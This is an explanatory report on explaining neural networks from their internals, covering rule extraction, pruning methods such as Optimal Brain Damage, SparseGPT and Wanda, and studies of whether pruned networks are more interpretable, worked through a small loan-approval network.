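# Explaining a neural network from its parts: model simplification, rule extraction and gradient analysis

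## What it means to explain a network from its parts

Decomposition-based interpretability explains a trained neural network from its weights, units and derivatives. In the rival approach, researchers feed the network inputs and look for a pattern in the outputs, without examining its internals. Work of both kinds goes back to the late 1980s. The expert systems of that time, which reasoned from explicit rules, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, but neural networks had no equivalent. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998), an Oxford doctoral thesis, lists aircraft, power stations, medicine and credit as areas where this is a problem. In credit, a refused applicant may have a legal right to ask why. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for turning a network into rules to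 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s, and after a lull, interest revived in recent years as networks came back into wide use.

### Units, weights and layers

A feed-forward neural network is a function made of many small calculations. Each one takes place in a unit, also known as a neuron. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed activation function. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, give the formula for a single unit as

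output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. Early papers often have a threshold in place of the bias. The two are the same number with opposite signs: with a bias of −2.9, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 2.9 before the total turns positive.

In the older literature, σ is usually the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any total into the range from 0 to 1. Another common choice is ReLU, which returns its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and a ReLU unit is active when its activation is above 0.

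A network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data for a case, one or more hidden layers compute from that data, and the output layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases, until its answers are close to the correct ones on a set of labelled examples. Training does not require any single parameter to mean something to a person, and a network can have a great many parameters. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million.

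### The loan network

Ten parameters are enough to show how the methods work. Take a network that decides on loan applications from four yes-or-no facts, each coded as 1 or 0: steady income (x1), collateral (x2), a landline telephone (x3) and a past default (x4). It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(2.1 x1 + 1.9 x2 + 0.1 x3 − 2.9)

h2 = ReLU(−0.1 x1 + 2.0 x4 − 1.0)

y = 2 h1 − 3 h2 − 0.5

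The output unit leaves its sum as it is, and the bank approves the loan when y is above 0.

An applicant with a steady income and collateral, no landline and no past default has the input (1,1,0,0). The total in the first hidden unit is 2.1 + 1.9 − 2.9 = 1.1, which is positive, so h1 = 1.1. The total in the second is −0.1 − 1.0 = −1.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.7, and the bank approves. If the same applicant had a past default, the second unit's total would be −0.1 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 0.9, the output would fall to 2.2 − 2.7 − 0.5 = −1.0, and the bank would refuse.

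Four yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different applicants, so the whole behaviour of the network fits in a small table.

| Income (x1) | Collateral (x2) | Landline (x3) | h1 | y without a past default (x4 = 0) | y with a past default (x4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
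| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | **1.7** | −1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | **1.9** | −0.8 |

Only two of the 16 applicants get a loan: (1,1,0,0) with y = 1.7 and (1,1,1,0) with y = 1.9. The landline moves y by 0.2 when h1 is active, but it never changes a decision.

### What it takes for the parts to make sense

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses the term decomposability for the idea that a model is understandable when its parts are. Each input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation. His example is a node in a decision tree that corresponds to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He distinguishes decomposability from two other kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and it is algorithmically transparent if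 people understand the procedure that trained it.

The loan network comes close to this standard. Its inputs are ordinary facts about a person, h1 is active only when income and collateral occur together, and h2 is active only after a default. But the weight of 0.1 on the landline has no obvious meaning, and neither does the weight of −0.1 that makes a default count slightly less against someone with a steady income. Training could easily produce weights like these.

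Later papers define decomposability differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) keeps the definition strict, so a model fails it if people can't understand the inputs. In *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), decomposability means understanding a model in terms of components such as neurons, layers and blocks, which is closer to a research programme than to a property that a model has or lacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three notions, and its version of decomposability requires components that people can analyse independently. This requirement is hard for even a tiny neural network to meet. In the loan network, for example, nobody can interpret the weight of 2.1 on income without looking at the neighbouring parameters. The weight makes no difference for an applicant without collateral, because the bias of −2.9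 outweighs it, but it is decisive for an applicant who has collateral and no default.

Lipton himself warns against taking weights at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight therefore reflects the choice of other features as well as the link between vaccination and flu.

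*Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that a single node is simple, a linear regression inside a non-linear function, but doubts that thinking at this level helps with the much more complex behaviour of the whole network. The loan network is too small to settle the question, because its two hidden units can be combined in a line of arithmetic. In a network with millions of units, a reader could have a perfectly clear account of each one and still have no idea what they do together.

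### Opening the network and querying it

The standard terms for how much access a method has to a network's internal representation come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They reviewed methods that turn trained networks into if-then rules and sorted them into three classes by "translucency", their word for this degree of access.

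Decompositional methods work at the level of single units. The procedure, as Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, restates it, is to take each hidden and output unit in isolation, analyse its weights and bias, and write rules that describe when that unit is on. A second step combines these local rules into one set for the whole network. (He credits the word "decompositional" to Craven and Shavlik, who used it in 1994.)

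Pedagogical methods ignore the network's internal structure. The researcher runs inputs through the network, then trains another learning program on the inputs and outputs to produce rules or a tree. TREPAN, the algorithm in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree by querying the network. Eclectic methods are hybrids. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe them as examining the units but producing rules that link inputs directly to outputs, without a set of rules for each unit.

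Querying works on any classifier and needs no access to the weights. Decompositional methods typically assume that each unit's activation takes one of a few discrete values after training, which isn't true of many networks. For the loan network, 16 queries are enough to describe its decisions completely. But a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible cases, so in practice a querying method works from a sample and can miss whatever happens outside it.

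Queries about a network's decisions also can't reveal everything about it, however many are made. The loan network has a connection from the landline, but no decision depends on it, so someone who sees only approvals and refusals will never find it, while anyone who reads the weights will find it at once. A customer who wants to know why the bank refused a loan doesn't need to know about the connection, but an auditor who suspects that the landline stands in for age or address probably does.

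### What the three families take apart

The decompositional class in the 1995 scheme covers only rule extraction. Model simplification and gradient analysis also start from a network's internals, and this report groups the three together for convenience.

Model simplification works on a network's parameters. The researcher removes some of them (pruning) or rounds them to a few allowed values (quantisation). The result is a smaller or coarser network of the same kind, which the reader still has to interpret. Decompositional rule extraction works on the units and produces rules written as sentences. For the loan network, one such rule is "if the applicant has a steady income and collateral, then h1 is active".

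Gradient analysis breaks down the output's response to the inputs and leaves the network whole. For one particular applicant, it measures how fast y changes as income changes slightly, and how fast y changes as collateral does. This gives one number per input, so the inputs can be ranked. This family is a borderline case under the definition, because anyone could estimate the same rates from outside the network by changing each input slightly and observing y, though software normally computes them exactly by working backwards through the weights. Corbett-Clark put sensitivity analysis under its own heading, next to the decompositional and pedagogical approaches, and that choice has some merit.

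Other surveys divide the field differently. Zhang and colleagues use "decompositional" only for rule extraction and put gradients under attribution, which covers methods that assign credit or blame to input features. El Mekkaoui and colleagues mention pruning mainly as a preparatory step that makes it easier to extract rules from a network. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, treat the removal of parameters as "global model reduction", give rule extraction its own heading, and discuss derivatives with respect to image pixels under the representation of units.

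"Decomposition" can also mean splitting a single prediction into contributions, rather than splitting the network into parts. The Alan Turing Institute's *Decomposition* page, part of a catalogue of techniques, lists methods of this kind and does not include rule extraction. One example is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from the output to the inputs. More recently, work on parameter decomposition has used the word for splitting the weights themselves into simpler components. Because usage varies, it helps to check what a paper's "decomposition method" decomposes.

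### Yardsticks

The oldest measure of how well such an explanation works is fidelity, which is how often the extracted or simplified model gives the same output as the original network. Accuracy compares the model's output with the correct answer, so a model with perfect fidelity is still inaccurate wherever the network is wrong.

Fidelity is simple to compute, but it is easy to overrate. The rule "refuse everybody" agrees with the loan network on 14 of the 16 applicants, a fidelity of 87.5%, but explains nothing about how the network decides. When one answer is much more common than the other, a high fidelity means little unless it is compared with the fidelity of a trivial rule like this one.

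Faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation identifies what the network's output depends on, is harder to measure. Suppose the bank's records contain no past defaults, every applicant with both income and collateral happens to have a landline, and nobody else has one. On those records, the rule "approve applicants with a landline" matches the network every time. Yet if an approved applicant gives up the landline, y drops only from 1.9 to 1.7 and the bank still approves. The rule therefore has perfect fidelity on the records even though it identifies the wrong input.

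Researchers can test this by masking the features that an explanation highlights, or adding noise to them, and checking whether the model's output degrades accordingly, as Xiao and colleagues describe. Their survey also counts agreement between a simple stand-in model and the original as a measure of faithfulness. That is too generous in the landline example, and it seems better to distinguish agreement from faithfulness.

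The third criterion is comprehensibility, for which the literature mostly uses size as a proxy. Diederich measures it by the number of rules and conditions per rule. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) cites a psychological reason to use size, the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, but adds that sparsity helps only in some domains.

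A small rule set can still be hard to understand. Diederich extracted rules from a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, that had learned to recognise the author of business news articles. The rule set scores well on the usual measure of size, with seven rules and 17 conditions in total, which mention only nine of 200 available words. But one rule attributes an article to the author if "market" is rare in it and "number" is fairly common, and it is hard to say what anyone learns from that. Diederich himself comments that rules of this type are hard to understand because they use single words out of context.

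Researchers also disagree about whether a model's size affects its interpretability. Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Zhang and colleagues count even the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, overwhelming as it may be, because it consists of explanations in terms a person can understand. By their definition, converting a network into ten thousand readable rules is a success, while on Lipton's view it might achieve nothing. Much also depends on whether the reader wants to understand the whole model or a single case. A balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves is far too big to take in, but any one applicant passes through only ten questions.

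Explanations can be global or local in scope. A global explanation covers the network's behaviour on all inputs, and a local one covers a single input. Zhang and colleagues allow for a middle ground, such as a rule that holds for a group of similar cases. A pruned network or a complete rule set is global. A gradient is local because it can differ from one applicant to the next, except in a purely linear model, where the same weights rank the inputs for everyone. In *Interpretability techniques*, a guide to the safety assurance of machine-learning systems, Ward also asks whether an explanation represents the model itself or only an approximation to it. The two questions are independent, since a gradient is exact but covers only one point, and a rule set can cover every applicant but be wrong about some of them.

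"Local" and "global" can have different meanings in older work. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that one early survey used "local" for methods that analyse one unit at a time and "global" for those that treat the network as a whole, so a method could be local in its procedure and global in its result. The overview by Xiao and colleagues still lists decompositional rule extraction as local, and also as model-agnostic, although it defines "model-agnostic" methods as only those that disregard a model's weights.

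## Pruning: how parameters are chosen and removed

Pruning sets some of a trained network's parameters to zero and leaves them there. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller, faster and better at generalising, and most pruning research still aims for this. Pruning is also attractive for explanation because a network with fewer connections might be easier to understand, which the next section examines.

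Pruning scores every parameter, deletes those with the lowest scores, retrains the rest, and repeats until the network's performance falls too far. Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied this procedure in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989) to a network that recognised handwritten digits. They scored each parameter by its "saliency", the rise in training error that deleting it would cause. Deleting 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters, about 60%, hardly changed the error after retraining on either training or test data. Deleting parameters at random raised the error too much to plot on the same graph.

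### Scoring the parameters

The simplest score is magnitude, |w|. A weight close to zero is nearly absent already, so deleting it should change little. But the effect also depends on how often the weight is used and what lies downstream of it. The two smallest weights in the loan network, one from the landline to h1 and one from income to h2, have the same magnitude, 0.1. If the loss is the squared change in y, summed over all 16 applicants, deleting the landline weight raises the loss by 0.08, while deleting the income weight raises it by 0.36.

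Deleting each parameter in turn to measure its cost was too laborious in 1989, even for a few thousand parameters. Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) estimates the cost from the curvature of the loss instead:

saliency = ½ · h · w²

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. Training ends near a minimum, where the slope is zero, so the cost of moving a parameter depends on how sharply the loss curves upwards around it.

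For the two small weights in the loan network, the formula gives the exact increases in error, 0.08 and 0.36. For the weight of 1.9 on collateral it gives 57.8, but the true increase is 21.2, because h1 switches off before the weight reaches zero, and y then stops changing. Le Cun and colleagues found a similar limit in the digit network. Their predictions were good for about the first 800 deletions, then drifted from the measured error as larger parameters were deleted and interactions between parameters began to matter.

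OBD ignores those interactions: it takes the cost of deleting several parameters to be the sum of their separate costs. Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), the 1993 method of Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, drops this assumption. It uses the full matrix H of second derivatives, which records how each pair of weights acts together. For weight number q,

saliency = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

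where [H⁻¹]_qq is the weight's own entry on the diagonal of the inverse matrix. OBS also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deletion, by adding −w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq times column q of H⁻¹.

When inputs overlap, the remaining weights can compensate for a deleted one. In the bank's records described earlier, applicants have a landline exactly when they have both income and collateral. Someone could therefore delete the landline's weight of 0.1, raise the collateral weight from 1.9 to 2.0, and leave every output on those records unchanged. OBS would estimate almost no increase in error from this deletion, whereas OBD would estimate a larger one.

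Hassibi and Stork compared the rules on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, OBD and OBS each selected a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by OBS could still compute XOR, and retraining did not fix the other two. From other random starts, magnitude and OBD sometimes led to the right deletion, while OBS always did. On a benchmark built from logical rules, OBS cut a network from 58 weights to 14 with no loss of accuracy.

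The difficulty is the size of H, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. H has more than six million entries for a network with 2,600 parameters, and about 49 quintillion for one with seven billion.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made the OBS approach practical for language models by pruning each layer separately to keep its outputs on some sample text close to the original layer's. The squared error in these outputs is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the OBS formula is exact for a single deletion, and the second derivatives depend only on the layer's inputs. The algorithm goes through the columns of the weight matrix in a fixed order and corrects only weights in columns it has not yet reached, which lets all the rows share one sequence of inverse matrices. This reduced the time needed to prune a 175-billion-parameter model to under 4.5 hours on a single processor.

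Wanda, short for "weights and activations", is simpler still. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score a weight by

score = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the weight's input: the square root of the sum of its squared values over the sample text. Deleting a weight changes its unit's total by w·x. Squared and summed over the sample, that change comes to w²‖x‖², and the score is its square root. A weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 40 therefore scores 4, and a weight of 1.9 on an input of norm 1 scores 1.9. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1, and Wanda would delete the 1.9. The difference is important in large language models because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest.

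Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a return to OBD, applied to each unit's own output instead of the network's final error. Scoring a seven-billion-parameter model this way took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Any such local score can overrate a weight that matters a great deal to its unit when the unit itself matters little to the network's answer.

### Single weights and whole units

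All these rules can pick out individual weights, which is called unstructured pruning. The weight matrices keep their shape and fill up with zeros, so pruning saves time only if the software or hardware can skip the zeros. A compromise is to require a regular pattern, such as two zeros in every four consecutive weights, which some graphics processors can exploit. In Sun and colleagues' tests, this pattern made a seven-billion-parameter model run 1.24 times as fast.

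Structured pruning removes whole units, layers or attention heads (the components of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another). Removing a unit also removes its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, so deleting h2 from the loan network removes four parameters. This leaves the reader fewer components to interpret, whereas unstructured pruning may remove connections but keep every unit.

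Structured pruning is also much harder to do without damage. Frantar and Alistarh note that good methods easily remove 90% of the individual weights from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, but that removing more than half of the weights in whole columns is difficult even with extensive retraining. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested structured pruning of language models at sparsities from 50% to 99%. At the high end of that range, most methods either crashed or returned models that could no longer predict text.

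Sometimes a large part of a network can be removed. Le Cun and colleagues plotted the saliencies in an older digit network with 10,000 parameters and found that they could remove its second-to-last layer. The squared error on test data rose by half, but the network misclassified fewer digits than before.

### Recovery, and training under a constraint

SparseGPT and Wanda are post-training methods, which prune a finished model using a small sample of text (128 passages in Wanda's case) and no further training. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that a light statistical adjustment after pruning improves predictions at 50% sparsity, also without retraining.

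Retraining can repair far more damage. Language models are usually evaluated by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a model whose perplexity was almost 37,000 just after structured pruning to 50%. Retraining on 50 billion tokens brought it level with models pruned by other methods. Damage measured straight after pruning is therefore a poor guide to how much the remaining parameters can relearn, although retraining cannot repair some deletions, as the XOR network shows.

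The alternative is to make sparsity a condition of training. In *The Unseen Frontier*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue that layer-by-layer methods hit a "sparsity wall" at 50–60% because small errors in each layer compound, and because matching the old layers is not the same as predicting text well. Their method, ELSA, minimises the whole model's prediction error while allowing at most k non-zero weights. It uses two copies of the weights. The first is trained on text, with a penalty for differing from the second. The second is a sparse version of the first, with all but the k most important weights set to zero. A running correction pushes the two together until they agree.

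Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, return to alternating pruning with training. Their method, ETAPS, deletes weights in 32 stages and trains a small part of the remaining weights after each one. It scores each weight by its magnitude times the average size of the loss gradient at that weight. They tested what each part of the method contributes on LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. At 50% sparsity, pruning in one step did as well as pruning in 32. At 90%, perplexity was 34.2 with one step, 22.0 with four and 21.0 with 32, but 463 without any training between stages. Scoring by magnitude alone was almost as good as the gradient-weighted score at 50%, but much worse at 90%.

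Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. It holds that a freshly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone from the same initial weights. To find these "winning tickets", they trained the full network, removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and repeated the process.

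Later work qualified the hypothesis by showing that larger networks often had to be reset to a point early in training rather than to the very start. For large language models, the repeated training usually takes too much compute, and current methods mostly look for sparse subnetworks in the finished model. Sun and colleagues argue that this model contains good ones that need no change to their remaining weights. Unlike the original hypothesis, this claim leaves open whether the subnetwork could have learned the task by itself.

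### How much language models can lose

At 50% sparsity, Wanda causes a modest loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues found that it reduced LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on seven standard tasks from 59.7% to 56.2%, and LLaMA-2-70B's only from 67.08% to 67.03%. Magnitude pruning reduced the 7B model's accuracy to 51.1%.

Randrianantenaina and colleagues extended the comparison to higher sparsities. The table shows their perplexity results for LLaMA-2-7B, with average accuracy in brackets. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.5 and an accuracy of 60.2%.

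| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | ELSA | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50,000 (33.6%) | 77.1 (35.3%) | 27.8 (41.7%) | 12.4 (46.7%) | 11.0 (49.2%) |
| 80% | 110,000 (33.1%) | 2,226 (32.3%) | 119 (32.5%) | 18.0 (41.8%) | 14.2 (44.5%) |
| 90% | 48,000 (32.8%) | 6,477 (32.6%) | 1,369 (32.2%) | 28.0 (38.4%) | 21.0 (38.8%) |

The comparison is uneven, since ELSA and ETAPS trained on 32,768 passages and the other methods used 128. Still, the two newer methods clearly get past the wall. Their accuracy beyond it is less impressive than their perplexities suggest. A model with a perplexity in the tens of thousands is useless, yet it scores about 33% on these tasks, so 33% is effectively the floor. The unpruned model scores 27 points above that floor, and ETAPS keeps about 16 of those points at 70% sparsity and only about 6 at 90%. Lee and colleagues write that models can lose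 almost 90% of their weights without significant degradation, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in accuracy from 60% to 38%.

Larger models have less of an advantage when 90% of the weights are removed. LLaMA-2-70B then has a perplexity of 11.7, about 3.5 times its original value, compared with 3.8 times for the 7B version. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they did not test reasoning, open-ended writing or whether safety training survives pruning.

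### Pruning the loan network

The loan network has seven weights, and magnitude pruning starts with the two of size 0.1. (The biases stay.) What remains is

h1 = ReLU(2.1 x1 + 1.9 x2 − 2.9)

h2 = ReLU(2.0 x4 − 1.0)

y = 2 h1 − 3 h2 − 0.5

All 16 decisions stay the same, though some values of y change slightly. The network is now easier to describe, because each hidden unit has weights only for the facts that switch it on, and the landline is connected to nothing. The simpler description suits a refused customer, but not an auditor who is suspicious of the landline, because pruning has deleted the connection the auditor was looking for.

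The next smallest weight is the 1.9 on collateral. Without it, the total in h1 is at most 2.1 − 2.9 = −0.8, so h1 is never active and y is never above 0. The network is now equivalent to the earlier rule "refuse everybody", which agrees with the original on 14 of 16 applicants but refuses the two that the original approves.

Retraining can bring them back only by creating new disagreements. If it moves the bias of h1 from −2.9 to −1.0, the network approves everyone with a steady income and no default, including two applicants who have no collateral, and agreement is again 14 out of 16. No setting of the remaining parameters can do better, because collateral no longer has any path to the output.

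Deleting unit h2 and keeping the collateral weight again gives 14 out of 16 correct. This time the network wrongly approves two applicants who defaulted.

A corrected measure of agreement tells some of these networks apart. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a study of pruned image classifiers, uses Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

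| Pruned network | Who gets a loan | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two weights of 0.1 | Income, collateral and no default | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| Also without the weight of 1.9 | Nobody | 14 of 16 | 0 |
| The same, with the bias of h1 retrained | Income and no default | 14 of 16 | 0.6 |
| Without h2, but with the weight of 1.9 | Income and collateral | 14 of 16 | 0.6 |

Kappa detects a network that refuses every applicant, but it gives the same score to one that ignores collateral and one that ignores defaults. These are very different errors to a bank, and finding them requires a separate comparison for each group, such as applicants with a past default, instead of an average over all applicants.

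The same thing happens in larger networks. Zhang reports that an image classifier pruned to 70% and then retrained stays within a few points of its original accuracy. Zhang also cites earlier findings that pruning harms some image classes far more than others.

One remedy is to make the check part of choosing what to delete. In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) disconnect each unit in turn and test the effect on each class separately, using 128 images per class. Units that significantly help even one class are removed last. On a measure of the accuracy retained across all levels of pruning, their method scored 80.3 for ResNet-50, compared with 24.0 for magnitude pruning. Much of that gain comes from deleting units during the analysis, so that each test takes account of earlier deletions. With the same test but no deletions until the end, the score was 42.3.

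## Whether a sparse network is easier to understand

The argument that pruning makes a network easier to explain has two steps. A unit with few connections is easier to describe because fewer inputs can affect it. And if every unit has few connections, tracing an answer back through the network should involve fewer units. The loan network supports the first step, since it became easier to describe after pruning removed its two weights of 0.1.

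The second step doesn't follow. Suppose a reader wants to know which of the four inputs and two hidden units decide who gets a loan. In the original network, the landline never changes a decision, but the other five parts are all necessary, and the same five are necessary in the pruned network. Pruning has removed one of the six weights that link these parts to one another and to the output, but there are just as many parts to explain.

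Researchers call a set of parts a circuit if it is enough to reproduce one behaviour when everything else stays at a fixed value. They measure a circuit's size in nodes (the parts) or edges (the non-zero weights between them), and some of the apparent disagreement about sparsity comes from this difference in counting.

The first tests looked at single units. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau applied network dissection to pruned versions of ResNet-50. This method checks how closely a unit's activity matches concepts that people have labelled in images. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, report that heavy pruning preserved most of the recognisable concepts. Zhang cites Frankle and Bau's paper as evidence that pruned units are no easier to interpret. The two summaries are compatible, since a unit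 can keep its meaning without becoming easier to interpret.

### Pruned vision transformers

Zhang tested whole decisions rather than single units, mainly on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. The model cuts each image into patches and processes them with attention heads and ordinary units. Zhang pruned the model to 70% and 90% sparsity, mostly with Wanda, and then trained the remaining weights for two more passes through the training images.

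Extra training changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang's control was an unpruned copy given the same extra training. One measure was how well the units that matter most to a class separate its images from all others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The original model scored 0.853, the unpruned control 0.773 and the 70% pruned model 0.791. The extra training caused the drop from the original score, and pruning seems to have reversed a little of it. In a second model, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score, so pruning has no consistent effect on units.

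The weights did become more orderly. Zhang sorted the units of each block into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them, then measured how much better the units separated than they did with randomly shuffled weights. This "modularity gap" doubled at 70% sparsity and almost quadrupled at 90%. Most of the increase at 70% comes from the positions of the zeros rather than the values of the surviving weights.

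To find the circuit for a class, such as American alligator, Zhang attached an on-off switch to each of the model's 74,160 nodes and trained the switches. A node switched off keeps its average activation whatever the image shows. The training penalised every node left on and every disagreement with the full model about whether an image shows an alligator. Zhang used the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels because switches trained on labels can learn rules that the model doesn't use. In one check, switches trained on labels turned images of an unrelated class into the target class with 92.9% accuracy.

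Zhang took two further precautions to make the circuits of different models comparable. A circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed more mistakes, so Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they all agreed equally well with their own models, at an average κ of 0.69. Transformers also rescale their activations to a standard size in a step called LayerNorm, which amplifies the remaining nodes when most are switched off. Because a few nodes can then have the same effect as many, Zhang blocked the amplification.

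| DeiT-III | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size (share of nodes) | Circuit's share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| Retrained without pruning | 81.6% | 0.27 | 0.24 points above the original | not compared |
| Pruned to 70%, retrained | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| Pruned to 90%, retrained | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

A typical circuit in the original model has about 11,000 nodes, and the circuits in the pruned models are slightly larger. At 70% sparsity, the extra training enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points and pruning by another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged them by 2.12 points, more than twice as much as Wanda. The circuits also overlap about as much as before. Nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class circuits make up 2.7% of the original model's nodes and 3.1% of the nodes at 90% sparsity.

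The pruned circuits look simpler if we count weights instead, with about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights is at least as large as it was before. Zhang counts nodes because a reader has to interpret them, which seems right if the hard part is working out what each node represents. The reader also has to follow the edges to see how one node affects the next, so a circuit with the same nodes and a ninth of the weights may still be a little easier to understand.

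The result on size depends on how the circuits are extracted. Without the block on amplification, the pruned circuits were smaller on average than the originals, but the difference was within the margin of error. Replacing the switched-off nodes with activations from other images, instead of averages, removed the size difference between pruned and original circuits at 90% sparsity but not at 70%. No variant reliably reduced circuit size. Whether pruning increases it is less certain, and the increase for Wanda, under one percentage point, would make little difference to anyone studying 11,000 nodes.

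Counting a circuit's nodes is useful only if the class depends on them, so Zhang tested whether restoring a circuit's deleted weights would repair the damage from pruning. Pruning the model to 70% in one step, without retraining, cut its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the deleted weights that lay inside the original model's alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring each class's circuit weights undid 93% of the total fall in the log-probability of the correct class, although the restored weights were 3.6% of those in the model's blocks. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. In the strictest comparison, the control weights came from outside the circuit but matched the circuit's own in layer, number and pruning score. Restoring them undid 8% of the damage, compared with 94%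 for the circuit's own weights.

This is good evidence of faithfulness, stronger than agreement alone. It applies only to the unpruned model's circuits, because Zhang did not run the test on circuits from pruned models. The circuits also help explain why pruning harms some classes more than others. At 90% sparsity, classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy.

### Sharper maps and blurred concepts

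Studies of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an answer, report better results for light pruning. Suwal and colleagues trained ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, on ten classes of image and pruned it in steps to 70% sparsity, following the lottery ticket procedure. Accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 84.0%.

They made maps with plain gradients and with a refinement called Integrated Gradients. The plain-gradient maps were most concentrated on a few pixels at about 10% pruning, and the Integrated Gradients maps at about 20%. To test faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and treated a faster fall in accuracy as a sign of a more faithful map. Plain gradients did best at 20% pruning. Integrated Gradients barely improved up to 20% and did best at 50–70%, although by then the maps looked noisier. Light pruning therefore gave the most concentrated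 maps with both methods, but by this test it gave the most faithful maps only with plain gradients.

Zhang's results suggest some caution about the deletion test. Pruned vision transformers lose confidence faster as pixels are deleted, even when the order is random. The advantage of a map's ranking over a random one shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. A steeper fall in confidence may therefore mean that the network has become fragile rather than that the map has become more accurate. Suwal and colleagues compared pruned networks with the original, not with random deletion, so fragility could account for part of the improvement they reported.

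The evidence on concepts comes from CRAFT, a method that cuts images into patches, groups the patches by recurring patterns in the network's activations and ranks the groups by their effect on the answer. For the class "parachute", the unpruned network's top groups showed bright canopies against blue sky, and they still did after 10–20% pruning. From 30% onwards, canopies were mixed with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures, and at 70% only the top group was still clearly about parachutes. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on visual inspection of one class.

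In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) tested four models trained on the full set of 1,000 classes. They measured how much of each saliency map fell within the outline of the pictured object. ResNet-18 had a "sweet spot" at 15% sparsity, where both this score and accuracy rose, and ResNet-50 had one at 25.8%. Of the two vision transformers, one had only a partial sweet spot, at 50%, and the other had none. Otherwise pruning mostly made the maps worse, with some exceptions at high sparsity.

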